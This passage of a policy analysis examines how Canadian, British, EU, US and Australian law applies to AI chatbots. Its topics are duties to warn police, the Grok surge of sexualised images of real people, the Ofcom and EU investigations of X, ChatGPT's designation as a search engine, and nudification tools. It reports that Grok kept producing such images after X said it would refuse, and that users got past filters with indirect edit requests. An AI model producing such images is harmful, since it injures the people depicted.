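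The bill contains no general duty to warn the police. Section 51 would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation in which a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or serious violence, and to refer the user to a suitable crisis service. Section 58 would require the company to disclose its criteria, if it has any, for telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about dangerous users. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. British Columbia said the bill fell short of what it wanted, and Sharma has since asked for changes to the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks those changes are unnecessary because the bill's duties and existing offences would give prosecutors enough, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026).

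### The privacy objection and the reply

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, objects in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions* that a company must monitor all conversations to find the few that section 51 covers. He adds that the bill does not define a suitable crisis service, so the term might include the police. He predicts that fines and vague wording will lead companies to report doubtful cases to be safe, and that the police will obtain private conversations for which they would otherwise need a judge's permission. He also predicts that users who expect this will avoid lawful discussion of subjects such as terrorism, extremism and their own mental health.

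Experience with therapists lends the last point some support. In 1976 California's highest court ruled, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Other states adopted similar duties at different times, and the economist Griffin Edwards used these differences to estimate in 2014 that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5%. Possible reasons are that patients stopped confiding in therapists or that therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single estimate and may not apply to chatbots, but it suggests that a duty to warn can cause deaths as well as prevent them.

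The rarity of attackers strengthens the objection. Suppose a chatbot has 300 million users, 30 of whom will commit a serious attack within a year. A detector that wrongly flags only one user in 10,000 would flag about 30,000 harmless people. If the company reported everyone flagged and the police visited them all, they would visit roughly 1,000 innocent people for every attacker. Some of those visits would go badly, especially if officers arrived expecting an armed person.

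Supporters of regulation reply that companies already read flagged conversations and decide in private whom to report. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University wants the law to make them disclose how they flag content, who reviews it, when they tell the police and how they handle cases in other countries. Privacy groups could then object if the threshold for reporting was too low, as could victims' families if it was too high. OpenAI's figures also suggest that a company can report sparingly, since its 200 referrals in a quarter were at most about one per million users.

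The reply is stronger on secrecy than on incentives. A disclosure rule does not push a company to report more or less, but a fine for failing to warn would push it to report everything, as American law does with child abuse images. Reporting everything may be acceptable for images, because they are illegal to possess and an officer can assess one in seconds. A threatening conversation is usually legal, and an officer may need days to find out whether the writer meant it. The best argument against a broad duty to warn is therefore that police could receive so many reports that they would be less able to recognise someone like Van Rootselaar.

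Neilson's point about monitoring is weaker. A chatbot has to process every message to answer it, so it could interrupt a dangerous conversation and suggest a helpline without any employee reading the exchange. The intrusion begins when the company stores the flagged conversation, shows it to staff or sends it to the police, and a law can set separate conditions for each step.

### What this implies for AI rules

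The CyberTipline record applies directly to AI companies' reports of child abuse images, because these companies have the same duty as other platforms to report to NCMEC. The number of AI-related reports will probably keep growing, and many will be useless until companies fill in the location, say whether a person has viewed the file and mark AI-made images. The improvements at Amazon and xAI suggest that larger companies will do so once NCMEC complains. Confidence in this forecast is high for large companies and low for small image tools, which may never register with NCMEC. The EU's ban on nudification tools has no comparable reporting channel, so police there will learn about offenders mainly from victims.

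SB 53 and the RAISE Act will probably not overwhelm the authorities with reports. They cover a handful of developers and set very high thresholds, so the authorities may receive only a few reports a year, each with enough detail to act on. The larger danger is that a developer misses an incident or decides that it does not qualify. Platform law offers little guidance on this, since NCMEC's problem was too many reports. California's first summary will be useful only if it states how many reports arrived, how long after each incident they came, and whether the developer or an outsider noticed the problem first.

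If Canada or any other country adds a duty to warn police about users, the wording of the penalty will matter most. A fine for every missed warning would probably lead companies to send large numbers of weak reports. Confidence in this prediction is moderate, because companies reacted to American law in this way. A fine only for ignoring the company's own published criteria would produce fewer and better reports, but it would also tempt companies to publish narrow criteria. An individual EU country that tried to impose such a duty on a company based in Ireland would risk losing in court, as Germany did in Cologne.

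Before choosing, governments could learn from the regular reports on referrals that OpenAI plans to start in early 2027. These would show whether its threshold is too strict or too loose if they included the number of flagged accounts, the number that human reviewers dismissed and the share of referrals that the police considered worth investigating. The police would have to supply the last figure, so any agreement between a company and a police force should require officers to tell the company what became of each referral.

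## How platform laws have been applied to AI chatbots and AI-made sexual images

European regulators have applied their platform laws to Grok and ChatGPT. Ofcom and the European Commission are investigating X over sexual images that people made with Grok, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. In both cases the law applied because of a feature that older services share, public posting for Grok and web search for ChatGPT. It is much less clear that these laws cover private conversations with a chatbot. Britain and the EU have filled part of that gap for sexual images with new legislation.

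### The images Grok made

Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to a photograph of a woman and tell Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, note that spreading a fake nude used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph of the target, generating the image in private and publishing it elsewhere. A single public request could replace all four, because the photograph was often already on X.

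xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok and owns X, introduced the image editing in December 2025. Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to the New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

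The reporters ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one that detected women and one that detected sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the full set, or 1.8 million images, probably showed women in a sexualised way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children.

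The Center's widely quoted estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images in its sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition adds more uncertainty, because the Center counted anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. Some of the 23,000 may therefore not meet the legal definition of child abuse material, and some of the 3 million may show invented people or people who had consented.

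X reacted within days, limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January. The following week it said the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. These limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, and the app reportedly kept undressing real people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

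The limits did not end the abuse on X either. Between 19 February and 27 March, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public Grok conversations and examined 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as successful requests to sexualise a real person, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the conversations examined. The user claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of the confirmed cases. Nine of the 839 users involved accounted for a fifth of the cases, so suspending them would have helped, but most users appeared only once.

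This 3% is not comparable with the Center's 65% because the researchers counted only explicit requests about real people. They also had no data from before the limits, so they cannot tell whether abuse fell. But they found that weeks after X announced the ban, Grok was still making pictures it was supposed to refuse.

In late 2025 the researchers asked X for data access under the Digital Services Act (DSA). X refused, so they collected the data through ten accounts of their own, which they concede probably broke X's rules.

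### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate steps to keep it from users, and removed it quickly. The original case also covered whether X kept children away from pornography.

Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information the following week. On 17 February it announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, in which its researchers would use the service through accounts and devices Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation. The audit ran in February and March, as did the academic study, so Ofcom's researchers had a fair chance of seeing the abuse that continued after X's changes. Ofcom's October update on the case contains no results from the audit.

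That update, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), reports one concrete finding, that accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could in certain circumstances still see pornography that X had placed behind an age check. X fixed the fault immediately. Ofcom then dropped the child-protection duties from the case, without deciding whether X had broken them, to concentrate on illegal content and on how X handles complaints about it. The age-check fault is the only one that Ofcom has publicly identified and X has corrected in this case, and it had no direct connection with the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation.

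Ofcom promised a further update before the end of the year. By early December, almost eleven months after opening the case, it had not issued even a provisional decision. Ofcom confirmed to Figueiredo (2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*) that X's May promises about hate and terrorist content belong to separate work.

X's first limits came three days after Ofcom's letter, but other pressures may also explain them. India, Malaysia and the United States had also begun investigations, the press was covering the story daily, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that month. Ofcom could not have imposed a block so quickly, because it must ask a court for one, and it described the legal test for such an order as "a high bar".

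### The Commission's case

The Commission opened its own DSA case on 26 January over the risks X created by building Grok into its service, including manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material. The case was still unresolved on 3 December, when Vergnolle, who had studied X's risk reports, called the outcome a test of the DSA.

Her study first examines X's omission of Grok from its first three risk reports. X offers Grok in three variants, and she argues from company law that Grok is either part of X's own service or a "related system", the DSA's term for connected technology whose risks the company must also assess. If she is right, the reports should have assessed Grok. X was also lenient in assessing child abuse material in these reports, describing it as a "highly adversarial area" but classing its spread as a "low risk item".

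Other evidence suggests that X had reasons to rate the risk higher. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users. Plaintiffs in the United States accuse xAI of training the model on abuse images and omitting standard safeguards, but these are still only allegations.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) puts the typical length of a DSA investigation at 18 to 24 months, so a decision would come between July 2027 and January 2028 at that pace. X's earlier case took almost exactly two years. The Commission may move faster this time because nobody disputes that child abuse material is illegal, but it still has to prove that X's assessments and safeguards were inadequate, which takes longer than proving that an image is illegal.

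### Shared images and private images

Ofcom's most important decision in the Grok affair was about what it could not investigate. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that it was unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Under its test, the Online Safety Act does not apply to a chatbot at all if

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users,
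- it does not search several websites or databases to answer, and
- it cannot generate pornography.

The Act covers a chatbot only in part if it fails one of these conditions. When the chatbot makes a picture without searching the internet, the Act applies to that picture only if users can share it with one another on the service or it is pornographic. If the picture is pornographic, the provider must check that the viewer is an adult.

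Under this rule, if a man uses a private chatbot to make a pornographic fake of a colleague, the Act may require the company to check his age but does not require it to protect the colleague. In February, Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks.

The gap exists because Parliament had social networks in mind, where harm occurs when one user's post reaches another, so the duties cover content that users share or find through a search. A private chatbot produces the harmful picture before any second user is involved, and the user may have sent it to a whole school by other means before it reaches a site that the Act covers. The limits that X imposed in January left a similar gap, since they applied to Grok's public account but not to the app, where British platform law was weakest.

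The table shows how the duties on companies differ for the same fake nude of a real adult, depending on where somebody makes it.

| Where the user makes it | UK Online Safety Act | EU Digital Services Act | US Take It Down Act | EU nudification ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a public thread on X | X must assess the risk, limit it and remove illegal images | X must assess and reduce the risk | X must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request | Supplier must have adequate safeguards |
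| In a private chat with a standalone app | Age checks if the image is pornographic | Unclear, unless the app is a "related system" of a very large service | Nothing until somebody publishes it | Supplier must have adequate safeguards |
| With a downloaded model on a home computer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing until somebody publishes it | Applies to whoever supplied the model or tool, not to the private user |

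British data protection law covers some of the private cases, because it applies when a company processes somebody's photograph, whether or not anyone else sees the result. It therefore suits the standalone app better than the Online Safety Act does. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they handled personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful images.

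### New laws against the tools

Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Sharing such images was already illegal. The new offence applies to private users, who are not covered by platform law or the EU's ban, but police must identify them to enforce it.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 went further and made the tools illegal. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the Act criminalises making, possessing or distributing a generator of child abuse images, and that it created a similar offence for generators of intimate images of adults. For child abuse images, prosecutors must show that somebody produced the tool intending to make such material, not just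 that the tool can make it.

Laws elsewhere use different tests. Texas prohibits developing or distributing a system with the sole intent of producing child abuse images, and Tennessee prohibits tools designed to produce them. Minnesota's law instead depends on what a service does. Anyone who controls a website or program must not let users nudify an identifiable person with it, unless doing so requires substantial technical or artistic skill from the user. That exception protects ordinary photo-editing software. The EU combines the two approaches by banning both purpose-built tools and general tools without adequate safeguards.

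xAI built Grok as a general assistant that also edits pictures, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that its purpose was abuse, and the British and Texas rules would probably not cover it. Minnesota's rule would cover it because users needed no skill, and the EU's ban would too if xAI's safeguards were inadequate. A rule based on intent works well against a site that advertises undressing women, because the site's purpose is obvious, but it works badly against a careless developer of a popular product.

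The EU's approach is harder on honest developers, because nobody can make a general image model incapable of sexual images without also making it worse at drawing people. A system that refuses 999 of every 1,000 requests for sexual fakes will still produce 1,000 of them if it receives a million requests. The EU requires "adequate" safeguards, so the AI Office and national authorities must decide how many failures are too many.

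The ban began to apply on 2 December. Because xAI supplies both Grok and the model behind it, the AI Office would probably handle a case, and it could examine the standalone app as well as the Grok account on X. Vergnolle's argument for enforcing existing rules first is convincing for Grok on X, where the DSA already applied and the Commission was slow to use it. The argument is weaker for the standalone app and for nudification sites, which are not part of a large social network.

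Britain has not yet closed the wider gap for chatbots, although two Acts of April 2026 give ministers powers to do so. Ofcom has meanwhile concentrated on the platforms where fakes spread. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the DSA's top tier. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. A chatbot that summarises web search results fits the second half of that definition, because the results need not be a list of links. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls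 ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it both converses with users and searches the web for them.

OpenAI supplied the figures that led to the designation. In October 2025 it reported an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, more than two and a half times the threshold. The Commission hoped to decide in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, but took until the end of August. By then the number had reached 159.1 million.

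The Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, allows four months from the formal notification before the duties begin, "i.e. by January 2027". By then, about fifteen months will have passed since OpenAI reported being far over the threshold. Secondary sources disagree about the start date. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), for example, gives the end of December 2026.

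The designation clearly covers the search function. OpenAI must assess how ChatGPT finds, ranks and cites sources, and how this affects elections, public health, children and the press. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the assessment must also cover advertising, which OpenAI had just announced for Europe, and that the company must publish an archive of the advertisements. Outside researchers can also request internal data, which will probably be more useful than their right to public data because conversations with ChatGPT are private.

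It is less clear whether the designation covers ordinary chat, where the model answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and compare this with the Commission's designation of Snapchat, which covered its social network but not its messaging. They think the DSA might still apply, either because the chat function could be a "related system" or because the Commission could examine the model's design as a source of risk in the search results.

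Vergnolle raises the same legal question about Grok. If the Commission decides that X should have assessed Grok as a related system, it can more easily argue that OpenAI must assess the chat and image functions that share an app with ChatGPT's search. That decision would not settle the question for ChatGPT, because X showed Grok's pictures to the public, while ChatGPT usually shows a picture only to the person who asked for it. A narrow decision on Grok could therefore leave much of ChatGPT's use outside the assessment, including requests for fake nudes, conversations about suicide and help with scams.

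The law firm Burges Salmon, in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, expects the developers of other AI assistants with web search to study the decision closely. The decision could affect them soon, because the Commission has said it will designate any service that meets the threshold. But this approach covers only chatbots that search the web. A chatbot with 100 million EU users and no web search would not qualify as a search engine, although it might pose greater risks to a lonely teenager than one with web search.

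### The 48-hour rule in its first months

The removal duty in the US Take It Down Act has applied since 19 May 2026. The Act does not require sites to publish how many removal requests they receive or how quickly they respond, so there is little public evidence yet of how they have met the duty, and the best evidence comes from before May.

In a 2024 experiment described by Fontana and colleagues, researchers reported nude images on X either as non-consensual nudity or as copyright infringements. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright, but after three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity. At the time, X could ignore a complaint about non-consensual nudity with little legal risk, while ignoring a copyright notice could expose it to large damages. The Act now penalizes platforms for ignoring either kind of complaint. Repeating the experiment would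 be a simple way to test whether the 48-hour rule works, and the result would be more informative than any company's own figures.

The other study, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), is less encouraging. It examined two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected posts from three other sites, including 4chan, between November 2024 and September 2025. For each site they used other kinds of pornography to estimate how many deepfake posts there would have been without the two events.

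Deepfake posts rose above the estimate on all three sites and stayed there for months. The researchers found no sign that the sites were taking such material down. One of the sites already held more than twice as many deepfake posts as the best available count for MrDeepfakes, so users had an alternative.

The study cannot show that the Act failed, because the removal duty had not started and prosecutors had hardly used the criminal provisions. The rapid improvement of image generators in 2025 also weakens the comparison, because it would have increased deepfakes relative to other pornography whatever Congress did. On one site, the rise began before either event. The result still resembles what followed FOSTA and the closure of Backpage, when activity moved to other sites.

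The Act also does not cover people who build the tools, write instructions or make fakes for private use, so the states have had to decide for themselves whether to ban the tools.

### Australia's action against nudification services

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, has acted against nudification tools under an existing law, the Online Safety Act. A mandatory industry standard under the Act has covered generative AI services and sites that distribute AI models since December 2024. In September 2025 the regulator formally warned a company based in Britain whose services people had used to make sexual fakes of Australian schoolchildren. The services drew about 100,000 Australian visitors a month, and the company faced a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The company blocked Australian users in November.

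Ofcom obtained the same outcome from several high-risk sites, and that outcome has the same limits here. But a warning achieved in three months what a fine might have taken years to do, probably because a company with a British address was easier to find than an anonymous operator.

Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, also changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. People who upload models must now take steps to prevent their misuse for child abuse images. This change to the supply of models may matter more than one company's departure. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found public model sites hosting 35,000 small add-on files that adapt a general image model to produce intimate images of particular people. Someone can train such a file on a home computer from a few photographs.

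Courts can also penalize individual offenders. In September 2025 a federal court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting sexual deepfakes of prominent Australian women on MrDeepfakes.

Companies that lead users to nudification tools have mostly acted under pressure other than legal enforcement. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that two app stores removed dozens of nudification apps after press coverage, and that searches for such apps on Google, Yahoo and Bing led to one within the first 20 results. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) argues for stricter regulation of the payment processors, model hosts and file-sharing services that forums for sexual fakes depend on. Nudification sites still receive more than 40 million visitors a month, according to a report cited by Mai and colleagues, so occasional removals have not made the tools hard to find.

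### Which duties reached AI services

Existing platform laws applied to AI chatbots wherever the chatbots did what platforms do. Regulators could require X to assess Grok's risks, hand over information and remove published images, because Grok posted on a social network. They could apply search-engine duties to ChatGPT because it searches the web. Age-check rules apply to chatbots that make pornography, as they do to pornographic websites.

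Britain or the EU needed new laws to ban supplying the tools, to make private creation an offence, and to protect people who test whether a model makes illegal images. Britain's protection for testers, which lets the government authorise organisations to do this work, is not yet in operation, and the United States has none. Without such protection, enforcement is harder because a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will produce child abuse images risks committing a crime if it does.

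The Grok affair partly supports legal scholar Ignacio Cofone's argument that regulators should control what a model can do instead of pursuing each image. Platform duties were enough to open cases about Grok on X, but they did not cover the same model in its own app. Australia's experience suggests a simpler remedy than a separate AI statute, because a regulator can extend an existing platform law to generators by amending its standards. Australia had done this a year before Grok's surge, but its action against nudification services does not show that the same standard would have prevented the surge.

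### Why sexual images may be easier to regulate

A fake nude is harmful in itself, so a company that refuses to make it prevents the harm directly. A phishing message is harmful only if someone sends it to a victim, and the same text might be an ordinary reminder from a bank. The developer of an image tool needs to know whether the person shown is real and has consented, while the developer of a chatbot that is asked for a message or code has to guess how the user will use it.

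Victims and outsiders can also recognise these images. The two estimates of Grok's output appeared within about three weeks of the surge because the pictures were public and anyone could sample them. Outsiders could not have counted scam messages written in private chats during the same weeks. Legislators agree about sexual images more readily than about political speech or hacking tools. Congress passed the Take It Down Act with support from both parties, and the EU added its nudification ban to the AI Act within a year of the scandal.

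These advantages are smaller than they appear. Most of the abusive requests that Fontana and colleagues found did not explicitly ask for a nude. Users asked Grok to shorten a dress, make fabric transparent, change a pose or copy a costume from a second photograph, and often combined several edits. A filter based on forbidden words would miss many of these requests, and one that blocks every change of clothing would also block virtual fitting rooms, which the EU's ban is not meant to cover.

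The study also gives a rough idea of how often a filter might be wrong. The researchers' AI model caught nearly all the abuse that three human reviewers had identified in a test sample, but the final reviewer did not confirm 1,117 of the 2,643 conversations the model flagged. Used as a filter, the model would have blocked about 2% of the other image conversations to stop the 3% that were abusive. Many companies would accept that rate for pictures of people, though it means about seven unconfirmed cases for every ten confirmed ones. The reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person.

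Identity is a harder problem for prosecutors. Mai and colleagues write that an image of an adult counts as non-consensual only if it depicts a real, identifiable person, but existing guidance does not specify how close the resemblance must be. A face swap starts from a known photograph, so it is usually clear who is depicted, but a wholly generated face may resemble someone by accident. Software and people do not always agree about whether two faces match.

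The Grok and nudification cases are therefore a good guide to how the EU's ban and the Take It Down Act will work on large, visible services, where regulators can test the product and victims can complain. They support fairly confident predictions about what the rules will cover, but less confident ones about how quickly they will be enforced, because neither Ofcom nor the Commission has finished its case against X. The cases are a poor guide to how SB 53, the RAISE Act or the AI Act's duties on the most capable models will affect scams, hacking or biological attacks, where a harmful request can look like legitimate work.
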